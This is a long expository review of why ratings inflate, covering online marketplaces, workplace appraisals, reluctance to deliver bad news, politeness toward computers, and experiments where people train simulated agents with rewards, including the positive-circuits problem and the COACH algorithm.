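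The formal model doesn't really capture the third step. In the verbal account, a low rating does more harm as ratings inflate, but in the model it does less. An appendix to the 2020 draft can restore part of the verbal account by adding a disastrous outcome that only weak workers produce and an extra reward for reporting disasters honestly. If weak workers cause a disaster on 10% of jobs and employers always report it, a worker with a bad rating has a 20% chance of being strong when everyone is honest. That chance falls to about 11% when employers report only a tenth of ordinary failures, because most of the remaining bad ratings are for disasters. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found something like this on eBay, where a seller's first negative rating cut weekly sales growth from 5% to −8%.

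The theory predicts less inflation where a bad rating doesn't hurt anyone the rater has dealt with. Filippas and colleagues point out that scores for products are lower and more spread out than scores for people, and that average reviews on Amazon have tended to fall over time. Wine ratings are a counterexample, since few people rating a bottle worry about the winemaker's feelings. On an online wine platform with more than 5 million reviews, scores rose strongly between 2014 and 2020, while the scores predicted from the reviewers' own text stayed flat.

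Habit may account for some of the inflation in ratings. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* describes reviewers who are less likely to inflate their ratings when they first join a platform and start to do so as they become part of its community. If reviewers learn from each other what score is normal, ratings could drift upward without anyone considering how a low rating would harm a seller.

### Fear of retaliation

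eBay used to let sellers rate buyers as well as the other way round. A buyer who left a negative rating could expect one in return, which was a good reason to say nothing or to be kind. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings. According to research by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl that Filippas and colleagues cite, the ratings became more informative and buyers became more satisfied. Ratings did not spread out very much, though. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis reported the median of 100% positive feedback in 2015, seven years after the change.

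Airbnb tried a milder remedy, hiding each review until both the guest and the host had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed, so that neither could retaliate in their own review. Andrey Fradkin, Elena Grewal and David Holtz found in an experiment that this reduced five-star ratings by only 1.2%. Scores also inflated on the labour market in *Reputation Inflation*, which had used the same kind of simultaneous reveal, with a 14-day window, since it opened.

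Retaliation through ratings therefore seems to be a real cause, but not the main one, on sites like these. The Airbnb result doesn't rule out subtler forms of pressure. A guest who has stayed in someone's home may feel obliged to be generous even if the host can't retaliate, and Fradkin and colleagues attribute the gap between private and public reviews to social closeness between guest and host.

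### Buyers who say nothing

Many dissatisfied buyers never leave a rating, so the average can be very high even if every rating is honest. In the 2017 paper, employers who gave bad private feedback were far more likely than others to skip the public rating.

To account for buyers who leave no rating, Nosko and Tadelis divided an eBay seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including those that buyers had not rated. Suppose two sellers each have 50 ratings, all positive, but one made 60 sales and the other made 100. Both display 100% positive feedback, but they score 83% and 50% on the new measure. In a large field experiment, eBay moved sellers with better scores up the search results for some buyers, and those buyers were more likely to return to the site.

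The measure recovered distinctions that the displayed ratings had lost, without requiring anyone to rate more harshly. But sellers couldn't see it. If eBay displayed it, sellers would have a reason to press every customer for a rating, and a missing rating might soon become less informative. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last under those conditions.

Getting more people to rate, the obvious alternative, has drawbacks. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, treats each review as a seller's true reputation plus an error, and sorts biases by whether they shift the average error, widen its spread or make one reviewer's error depend on another's. More reviews reduce the random spread, but they may worsen a shift in the average, for instance if the additional reviews are fake or come mostly from satisfied customers. *Harvesting Ratings*, a theoretical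 paper, concludes that making it easier to rate produces more ratings but makes each one less informative.

The same paper identifies low prices as a source of high ratings, separate from kindness and silence. Customers rate value for money, so later buyers can't tell whether a good rating was for quality or for a low price. A low-quality new seller can charge very little at first, collect good ratings and then raise the price. Those ratings may be honest about the deal each customer got, but they will mislead anyone who relies on them to judge quality.

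### The wording of the scale

Five stars can mean "outstanding" or "nothing went wrong", and most sites leave customers to decide which. One remedy is to describe in words what each rating means. A randomised trial on an online labour market added a question to the feedback form and varied its wording and possible answers. Some scales offered several grades of good, with the highest reserved for exceptional workers. Employers who saw such specific descriptions spread their ratings out much more, and the ratings indicated quality better.

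The trial shows that raters can draw distinctions they don't usually record, but it doesn't show whether they would keep doing so for years. Filippas and colleagues expect that raising the top of the scale or adding new things to rate would relieve inflation only temporarily, and Harvard's written definition of an A didn't keep A's rare. If employers learn that workers with the second-best label don't get hired, they will have the same reason to avoid giving it as they now have to avoid giving four stars.

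A quota on top ratings can prevent inflation when one person rates many people at once. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers give the "most qualified" rating to no more than half of the people they evaluate, and Harvard hopes its cap on A's will curb grade inflation. But most marketplace customers rate one seller at a time, often months apart, so there is no group to apply a quota to.

Platforms may also have little incentive to fix rating inflation. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* studied a site that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighbourhood. The change raised the average rating and narrowed the differences between listings, and purchases and sales rose in one part of the results. A site that earns money from transactions can benefit from ratings that make everything look good, at least until customers stop believing them.

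### What crowded ratings still reveal

John Horton, who co-wrote *Reputation Inflation*, said in INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022) that reputation systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". The research is less bleak. In 2017 Horton and his co-authors wrote of a path towards uselessness, but in the abstract of the 2020 draft they say only that ratings become less informative in the long run. An appendix to that draft contains evidence of such a decline on the labour market.

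The private answers show how much information remained in the public scores. Combining the columns of the table, about 81% of employers gave a public score above 4.75, and only about 5% of those privately leaned against hiring the worker again. Among employers who gave a lower public score, about 57% did. A reader who knew that most scores were above 4.75 could therefore learn a lot from a 4.5, although it looks like a very good mark. But about a quarter of the dissatisfied employers also gave scores above 4.75, and no statistical correction could distinguish them from the delighted ones using the score alone.

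Many ratings together can reveal more about a seller than a single rating can. Suppose that 1% of a good seller's ratings are negative, compared with 10% of a bad seller's. One positive rating does little to distinguish the two sellers, but after 25 ratings, the good seller has a 78% chance of having no negative ratings and the bad seller has a 7% chance. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of how people learn about sellers from ratings to eBay data, allowing for buyers who leave a rating only when they have learned enough from the purchase. They estimate that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type is above 95%.

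Accumulated ratings can distinguish good sellers from bad ones more easily than they can rank sellers who are all fairly good, and they are of little benefit to a newcomer who has only two or three. They separate good sellers from bad only because customers complain about the two groups at different rates. If customers were so reluctant to complain that both groups got negative ratings equally rarely, even a thousand ratings would not help tell them apart.

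## Experiments on why raters are generous

Marketplace employers gave harsher ratings in private than in public, but so many conditions vary at once in a marketplace that researchers can seldom tell from its records which ones made people generous. Experimenters can keep the work the same and change one condition, such as what the score is for or whether the rater is visible. They can also have people rate a machine, which has no feelings to hurt.

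### Ratings that decide pay

In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that managers would be more lenient when a rating decided someone's pay or promotion than when it was for research or training. About half of the later studies supported this prediction. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775. Each experiment told some raters that their scores would count towards decisions such as pay, and others that the scores were for research or staff development.

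Scores that counted averaged 0.25 standard deviations higher than research scores, enough to move an average employee to about the 60th percentile of the research scores. The paper's main figure is 0.32 because Jawahar and Williams correct for the unreliability of ratings by dividing 0.25 by the square root of an assumed reliability of 0.60. They gave all 22 studies equal weight because three of them supplied 92% of the sample and would otherwise have dominated the result.

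The results varied far more than chance would explain. By their estimate, the effect in different settings could range from −0.46 to 1.11, so in some places high stakes may even make raters harsher. Some of the variation follows a pattern:

| Studies | Extra leniency when the rating counts (standard deviations, corrected) |
|---|---|
| In workplaces and other real settings | 0.41 |
| In laboratories | 0.09 |
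| Raters from organisations, such as managers | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 0.22 |
| Superiors rating subordinates | 0.40 |
| Subordinates rating superiors | 0.09 |
| Work observed live | 0.41 |
| Work described on paper | 0.15 |
| Work on videotape | −0.04 |

The effect is largest when managers rate real subordinates, whom they will have to keep working with. It is small or absent when people rate strangers on paper or on tape. Several rows are based on few studies; only six studies were done in laboratories, and only two used videotape. Each study also appears in several rows, so the table can't show which condition matters most.

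These figures measure only the leniency that stakes add. Raters may also be lenient when rating for research, but the experiments had no independent measure of merit to check this. The meta-analysis compared average scores, not their spread, so it doesn't show whether stakes push scores closer together. Some indirect evidence suggests that stakes make ratings less informative. In an earlier review, job interviews predicted later performance ratings better when the ratings were for research (a correlation of 0.47) than when they were administrative (0.36). Intelligence tests showed the reverse, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for administrative ones, but the administrative figure came from only 581 people.

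The extra leniency is probably also uneven. Jawahar and Williams cite interviews with managers who inflate ratings to reward subordinates they like or to encourage loyalty, and who sometimes mark down rebellious subordinates who do good work.

Changing the rating form might reduce the effect, which was 0.34 on ordinary rating scales, 0.18 on forced-choice forms, and 0.03 on scales that tie each score to an example of behaviour. Forced-choice forms make the rater choose between descriptions, and employers introduced them to prevent deliberate inflation. But only three studies used forced choice and two used behavioural examples, and the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

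Another option is to make raters justify their scores, which may reduce leniency, according to two studies cited by Jawahar and Williams. It probably matters whom they answer to, since a manager has a reason to be accurate when defending a score to a superior but a reason to be kind when defending it to the employee.

Rater training should help people who misjudge the work or read the scale differently from their colleagues. It is less likely to reduce deliberate inflation. According to research cited in the meta-analysis, managers usually recognise poor performance, and the hard part is getting them to record it.

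### Reluctance to give bad news

A low rating is bad news for the person who gets it, and people tend to avoid delivering bad news. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes the classic demonstration, a 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. People who thought they had come to compare deodorants overheard a message that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately, about very good news in one group and very bad news in the other. When Lester walked in, nine people in the good-news group gave him the full message at once, compared with two in the bad-news group. People with bad news were more likely to tell him only that he should call home. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

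People also delay bad news in ordinary work. Dibble (2008) cites a study in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* of an agency for disabled people, where staff took longer to notify applicants who were refused aid than those who were granted it.

People might withhold bad news because they hate to cause distress, or because they fear that the other person will think badly of them. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tried to separate these motives in 1987. They asked people to give test results to someone who had supposedly done well or badly, and told some participants that the test-taker could see them. Participants hesitated to deliver a failing score only when they thought they could be seen. Bond and Anderson concluded that the reluctance is a public display. If so, anonymity should remove most of it.

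Dibble points out that people who can't see each other may also feel less of each other's distress, so the experiment doesn't rule out sympathy. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes another test of anonymity, in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The finders had no connection to the recipients. When the message was important, finders in every city except Madrid returned a larger share of the postcards with good news than of those with bad news. Some reluctance seems to remain even when nobody is watching.

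The postcard results could also mean that people enjoy passing on good news but aren't especially reluctant to pass on bad news. Dibble tested this in an experiment with 114 people, in which some had to give a stranger a high score, some a middling one and others a low one. Delay and reported reluctance both rose steadily as the score fell, which suggests that people avoid giving bad news and also like giving good news.

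If people soften ratings in the same way, they will raise the worst scores most, which would narrow the gap between good and bad work. But most of these experiments measured hesitation, and hesitating for a few seconds is different from giving a false score.

Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found more support for sympathy. Students imagined glimpsing a close friend's exam score before the friend asked about it in person, by text or by email. Among the 309 students in the analysis, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.44 out of 7 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. The channel made no difference. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much more strongly than fear of being blamed, with standardised coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12.

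These students were predicting their own behaviour, though, and Bond and Anderson had suspected that people want to sound caring when they explain their silence. Bond and Anderson also studied strangers, while Dibble's students imagined giving the news to a close friend. Both motives are probably real, and it isn't clear how much anonymity would reduce the reluctance.

People have some reason to fear being blamed for bad news. The British Psychological Society describes 11 experiments in which Leslie John and colleagues found that people think poorly of someone who brings them bad news, even when that person clearly had no control over it.

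Raters who do give negative feedback may phrase it so gently that it is hard to recognise. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), 156 people wrote comments on performances that had earned between zero and three hearts. The instructions varied, asking them to try to be informative, considerate or both. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested how well a language model could classify 135 comments of this sort from a dataset by Zhao and Hawkins. The model recognised all 31 blunt comments but only 1 of the 14 that hinted at criticism. A typical hint was "It was interesting", from a speaker whose private rating was 0 out of 3.

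The people who labelled the comments knew the speaker's private rating, but the model wasn't given it. Software that looks for satisfaction in chatbot conversations usually has no private rating either, so it may miss the same hints.

### Whether people are polite to computers

A rater can't hurt a machine's feelings or career, so if people were polite only because they had weighed those risks, they should stop being polite when they rate a machine. Nass, Moon and Carney tested this in a study first reported in 1994. A computer showed students 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and told all of them that they had got the same eight questions right. It also praised its own teaching. Students then rated the session on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly", either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room.

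Students gave an average of 5.6 out of 10 when the computer asked about itself and 4.5 when the other computer asked. The difference is large, but each group had only ten students. The experiment became a foundation of the "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give social cues. On this theory, the habit evolved when only living things behaved socially, so experience with computers shouldn't weaken it.

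Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and the original scripts. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to computers only while a computer that talked about itself was a novelty. The original result may also have been a fluke, a serious possibility because that experiment had ten people per group. A failed replication 30 years later can't show which explanation is right.

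The replication has weaknesses of its own. Participants may have assumed that the two computers shared data and so been polite on both. The sample was also too small to rule out a small effect. A rough confidence interval extends to about 0.3 standard deviations, as large as the average effect of pay and promotion on appraisals.

Results for other devices are mixed:

- **Handheld computers:** in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people tried out handheld devices and then listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of politeness.
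- **Smartphones:** Carolus and colleagues had 108 people evaluate a phone. Ratings were the same whether people entered them on that phone or on another one supplied by the researchers, but were lower when people used their own phone.
- **A virtual character:** Hoffmann and colleagues found that people rated a life-sized character as more competent when it asked for the rating itself than when they filled in a questionnaire in the same room. Three other scales showed no significant difference.
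- **Smart speakers:** Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, found that people gave a speaker better ratings directly than they gave it on a separate computer. The experiment had 100 participants.

The smart-speaker result is the best evidence that people still rate some machines politely. But a speaker has no screen or keyboard, so people who rated it directly presumably answered aloud, while the others used a computer. Saying a harsh score aloud may feel different from entering it on a screen, whatever the listener is. Nass and colleagues avoided this problem by using two identical computers.

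Schneider also found reciprocity in a separate experiment with 66 people, who gave more help to a speaker that had helped them earlier. They helped by completing optional tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that they would also give the speaker a higher score.

In a Barna Group survey of US adults reported in Speech Technology's *Not So Natural Language*, three in four Millennials and Gen Xers who used generative AI at least monthly said they tried to be polite when prompting it. Two in five Millennials thanked it for answers. About one in five users of digital assistants felt that these tools might be capable of emotion. But the survey didn't cover ratings, and people who are polite to a chatbot can still rate its answers poorly.

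Even when people treat machines socially, they seem to do so less than with other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a test of everyday considerateness for use with robots and found that people were less considerate to them than to humans. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the social-actors theory, that politeness varies with the device and may fade as the device becomes familiar, though the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the theory a "useful theoretical anchor".

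None of these rating experiments used a modern chatbot, which converses far more fluently than a smart speaker from 2022 or a desktop computer from 1994. If the social-actors theory is right, users should therefore be more polite to it, though on Heyselaar's account that politeness should fade as chatbots become ordinary. Researchers could easily test for this politeness directly by having some users rate the chatbot in the conversation and others rate it on an unconnected website.

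### Which causes apply to people who rate AI

Most of the evidence on raters' generosity comes from studies of people rating other people. Metz and colleagues argue that research on training models with human feedback often disregards human factors, and the claim that raters of models are lenient is based largely on analogy with those studies.

A paid annotator who scores a model's answers is in much the same position as someone rating work on paper in a laboratory, where higher stakes did little to make raters more lenient. The answers have no human author for the annotator to meet. But the annotator's employer may check the scores, which could encourage accuracy or simply agreement with other annotators.

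Chatbot users talk with the system they rate, so politeness and gratitude are more plausible explanations for generous ratings. Users also choose whether to give feedback, which can raise or lower the average rating. Complaints far outnumbered praise in the WildChat follow-up messages.

Someone who reviews an AI agent's work, such as a programmer checking its code, may be more like a manager. The agent has no career to protect, but a colleague may have built it or submitted its work. Rejecting the work also means more to do, often for the reviewer, which could make approvals generous even when the reviewer isn't trying to be kind.

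In the table, "inference" marks a judgment that no experiment or record described so far has tested on that kind of rater.

| Cause, and evidence from other settings | Paid annotator | Chatbot user | Reviewer of an agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm to the person rated:** on a labour marketplace, private scores rose once they could affect hiring | Unlikely, as no person is being rated (inference) | Possible for users who think the chatbot has feelings; some hold this belief, but its effect on ratings is an inference | Unlikely, unless a colleague's reputation depends on the agent (inference) |
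| **Confrontation:** people hesitated over a failing score when the test-taker could see them | Unlikely, as annotators don't face the model's developers (inference) | Possible when the chatbot itself asks; Schneider found an effect with speakers and Heyselaar none with desktops, so applying either to chatbots is an inference | Possible if the reviewer must explain a rejection to a colleague (inference) |
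| **Retaliation:** eBay ratings became more informative after sellers lost the power to leave negative ratings | Unlikely from the model; an employer might penalise unusual scores (inference) | Unlikely (inference) | Possible from a colleague, unlikely from the agent (inference) |
| **Effort:** no experiment above isolates it | Plausible where pay rewards speed, though haste could also produce random scores (inference) | Plausible, as thanks are quicker to write than a detailed complaint (inference) | Plausible, as finding and fixing a fault takes longer than approving the work (inference) |
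| **Selective response:** dissatisfied marketplace employers often skipped the public rating | Unlikely if annotators must rate every item (inference) | Yes, but the WildChat messages suggest that it need not raise ratings | Unlikely if every piece of work needs a decision (inference) |
| **Reciprocity:** people did more optional tasks for a speaker that had helped them | Unlikely, as the model has done nothing for the annotator (inference) | Plausible after useful help; the speaker experiment measured favours, so an effect on ratings is an inference | Possible after a long collaboration with the same agent (inference) |

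## Experiments in which people train an agent with reward

In these experiments, a person watches a simulated robot or animal and presses one key to reward what it has just done and another to punish it. The program turns each press into a number, usually +1 or −1, and uses these numbers to choose its later actions, whereas no machine learned from the scores people gave in the experiments on politeness towards computers. The tasks are small, such as finding a way through a maze, and training often takes only a few minutes. But the experimenter knows exactly what the agent was supposed to learn, and so can see how people's generosity affects its behaviour.

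### More reward than punishment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach Sophie, a virtual robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. The teachers dragged the mouse up to give a positive reward and down to give a negative one. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive.

An agent that performed well could deserve that much praise, so the start of training, when Sophie performed worst, is more revealing. In the first quarter of training, 16 of the 18 teachers gave more positive rewards than negative ones, according to a later paper by Thomaz and Breazeal that Knox and Stone (2014) cite in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

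Knox and Stone use the term reward positivity for how far a trainer's rewards lean towards the positive. They measured it in their earlier experiments, in which 27 people taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game, and many of those averaged less than one, yet their trainers also gave more reward than punishment.

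Those eight trainers are the best evidence of leniency here, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The trainers were rewarding individual moves, and an agent that loses every game can still make some sensible ones. The figures also don't show generosity rising over time, so they are not evidence of feedback inflation.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons why the feedback leaned positive. People may have treated Sophie as a social being who needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Or they may have stopped punishing her because she didn't visibly react. Fifteen of the 18 teachers also rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently as a hint to pick it up rather than a judgment of past work.

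A small study bears on the second explanation because its robot couldn't respond to feedback. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. Each person saw two successes and two failures with a plain face on the robot, and two of each with a cute face that had larger eyes. People pressed keys to give positive or negative feedback, knowing that the researchers would use it only later. They still gave more positive feedback than negative, so frustration with an unresponsive learner can't fully explain the imbalance.

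The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 for the cute face and 1.71 for the plain one. Eggers and colleagues conclude that cuteness had a statistical effect, but their test gave p = 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The robot's gripper also broke for some participants, and the order in which people saw the faces affected their opinions of the robot. The study therefore doesn't establish that people are more lenient with a cute robot, though the idea is plausible.

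### Positive circuits

Generous rewards can ruin the behaviour of an agent that plans ahead. How far ahead it plans depends on the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ before adding it to the total it tries to maximise. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the agent is called myopic. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. If γ is 1, a reward counts in full however distant it is.

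Suppose an agent can walk to its goal in ten steps, earning 1 for each, after which the task ends. It can also walk in a circle for as long as it likes, earning an average of 0.5 a step because the trainer praises some of the moves. With γ at 0.99, the two choices are worth:

- **Circling forever:** 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99² + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50
- **Walking to the goal:** (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.6

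The agent will therefore circle, even though every step towards the goal earns twice as much. To make it head for the goal instead, the trainer would have to raise the reward for the last step to about 45. With γ at 1, no finite reward would be enough, because the circle's total is infinite. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. An agent that discounts future rewards more heavily avoids it. With γ at 0.7, for example, circling is worth about 1.7 and walking to the goal about 3.2.

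The same example shows when uniform leniency matters. Suppose the merited rewards are 0 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step around the circle, and a lenient trainer adds 1 to both. The last column shows a version of the task that never ends, where the agent goes straight back to the start whenever it reaches the goal.

| Choice, with γ = 0.99 | Task ends at the goal | Task never ends |
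|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal, merited rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Circle, merited rewards | −50 | −50 |
| Walk to the goal, 1 added to every step | 9.6 | 100 |
| Circle, 1 added to every step | 50 | 50 |

In the task that ends, the agent collects the extra 1 only while it is still walking, so leniency adds the most reward to whichever choice takes longest. If the task never ends, the agent collects the extra 1 on every step forever, whatever it chooses. This adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to both totals, so the difference between them stays at 50.

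Knox and Stone tested whether real trainers create such circuits. They built on TAMER, a method that learns to predict how much a trainer will reward each action in each situation. TAMER is myopic and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. For most of their experiments they used VI-TAMER, which makes the same predictions but plans ahead using a discount factor the researcher chooses.

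The first test used the recorded rewards of the 19 people who had taught the simulated car. The car is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to each person's rewards and trained new agents on it with different discount factors (γ). They ended any attempt that lasted 400 steps. The agents never reached the top with any of the 19 models when γ was 1, or with 18 of them when γ was 0.99. The researchers watched agents trained on five of the models with γ at 1, and all five were going in circles.

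For all 19 models, the agent with γ at 1 collected more predicted reward per attempt than the agent with γ at 0. This test is weak because the trainers had originally taught a myopic agent and might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently.

In the second test, trainers could adapt to the agent they were teaching. People recruited online taught a robot frog called Kermitbot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each agent used one of five discount factors. Training stopped when the frog reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Agents with higher discount factors did worse, and the difference between agents with factors of 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), though each group had only seven to ten trainers.

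Knox and Stone then searched the reward model learned from each trainer for loops with a positive total reward. Of the 42 models, 35 contained at least one such loop. Even among trainers who had given more punishment than reward, half had created one.

The experiment also showed that the balance of reward and punishment people give depends on the agent they are training. Every trainer of a myopic agent gave more reward than punishment, but most trainers of agents with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer, whose agent had γ at 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Within each group, agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than those that did. Some trainers evidently learned to give less reward or more punishment when a high ratio failed, but many didn't adapt enough in a few minutes of training.

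### Two remedies

The simplest remedy is to make the agent myopic. Knox and Stone found that earlier researchers had mostly chosen unusually low discount factors for learning from people, apparently without noticing the pattern, and the positive circuits problem is a good reason for that choice. But a myopic agent learns only which action to take in each place, not what goal those actions serve, so the trainer has to correct it step by step.

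Another remedy is to make the task never end, as in the last column of the table. Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with 107 trainers, but Kermitbot now returned to the start after finding the water and continued earning rewards. Agents with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 did about equally well, and reward positivity was no longer associated with failure.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the water five times and blocked their usual route. Of those with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. Human reward can therefore teach an agent where the goal is, as well as a sequence of moves, if the task is set up to allow it.

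The second remedy, making the task never end, no longer clearly helped when the agent planned less thoroughly. VI-TAMER recalculated the value of every square in the maze about 40 times per move, which would be impossible in a task with millions of situations. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version that, like many practical algorithms, mostly updated squares near the agent. It took a median of 250 moves to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

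Knox and Stone again suspect reward positivity. Each square starts with a value of zero and most rewards are positive, so the squares the agent has already considered soon look better than the ones it hasn't. The agent therefore stays near where it started, and the trainer never gets a chance to reward the moves near the goal. Starting every square at roughly the average reward might help, but they left that for later work.

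By the arithmetic in the table, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. The result shows that doing so can still stop a learner from finding that policy.

A trainer could also avoid positive circuits by giving only punishment, since the agent would then minimize it by finishing as soon as possible. That works only if every ending is good. Knox and Stone added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the water, so an agent that received only punishment would probably have headed for the pit. In the version that ended at the pit or the water, the weaker planner did better than the thorough one. Knox and Stone suggest that it was less able to find the positive circuits that its trainers had accidentally created.

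### Praise as a message

The positive circuits problem assumes that an agent should treat praise as something to collect, but people may mean it as information about whether an action was right.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to help train cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping in the garden. People saw one move at a time, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses to six moves that would take a dog along the path and back to the start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog seeking treats could have kept gaining reward by repeating this loop indefinitely.

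*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer account of the experiment by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, gives these trainers' average response as −0.03, which is close to zero, so they were not generous overall. Reward positivity makes positive circuits more likely, but a balanced trainer can also create them by praising correct steps more than punishing the mistakes that lead back to those steps.

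The trainers also seem to have understood that praise could outweigh scolding for a dog. When asked, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. If they had meant praise as a reward, they should have seen the problem with rewarding a dog for walking in circles. Their behaviour makes more sense if praise meant "that was the right move". A dog that understood it that way would learn the route and go into the house.

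About half the trainers fitted this description closely. Another large group praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go, but a reward-seeking dog could exploit their feedback even more easily, by walking back and forth.

In a second experiment, people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance so that it seemed to improve, and it walked the route perfectly on days six and seven. On the last day it walked the six-step circuit, and 24 of 37 people gave it a positive total reward. In a longer version with seven perfect days in a row, the average total for the circuit fell to about zero. People still praised correct steps, but less than before.

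Praise might fade because trainers get tired, or because they expect more from a dog that has improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Each person watched a virtual dog take the same route twice, and that route was bad, "alright" or good depending on the person's group. Everyone then watched the dog take an alright route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. The researchers compared the groups' responses to the first step of this third route, on a scale from −50 to 50.

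| The dog's first two routes | Average response to the same "alright" step |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Tiredness can't explain the difference, because all three groups had watched the same number of routes. So a trainer's reward for an action depends on the learner's current policy, and +10 may mean "better than usual" rather than "good".

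MacGlashan and colleagues compare this kind of feedback to the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows that policy in s as well. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Once the agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, which would explain why praise fades as a pupil improves.

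Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback in this way. Praise makes the agent's last action more likely, and punishment makes it less likely. The algorithm doesn't estimate how much reward each action deserves. Mathematically, the feedback can be too high by any amount, as long as the excess is the same for every action the agent could have taken in that situation. The effect of leniency therefore averages out over many trials only if the leniency is uniform. On any single trial, undeserved praise still makes the action it follows more likely.

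In a demonstration on a wheeled robot, an algorithm that treated the size of a reward as the value of an action made the robot abandon a correct behavior after it was rewarded. A trainer used many quick rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single reward was so much smaller than the earlier burst that TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still.

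COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH worked, so the experiment wasn't a fair comparison and doesn't show how the two algorithms would perform with ordinary trainers.

### What silence means

Trainers often give no feedback, and many algorithms record this as a zero. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues found that the meaning of a lack of feedback depends on the trainer. They had people teach a virtual dog to chase rats from a field, and sorted the training sessions by whether the trainer usually responded to correct moves and whether the trainer usually responded to incorrect ones.

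| Usual strategy | First two studies (sessions) | Third study (sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward correct moves and punish incorrect ones | 93 | 446 |
| Reward correct moves, stay silent after incorrect ones | 125 | 59 |
| Stay silent after correct moves, punish incorrect ones | 6 | 4 |
| Mostly stay silent | 3 | 10 |

The first two studies sought out some experienced dog trainers, who often teach by rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour. The third used online workers, most of whom responded to both good and bad moves. It also replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow for some people. People's strategies did not differ significantly between the dog and the robot, or between the snake and the arrow.

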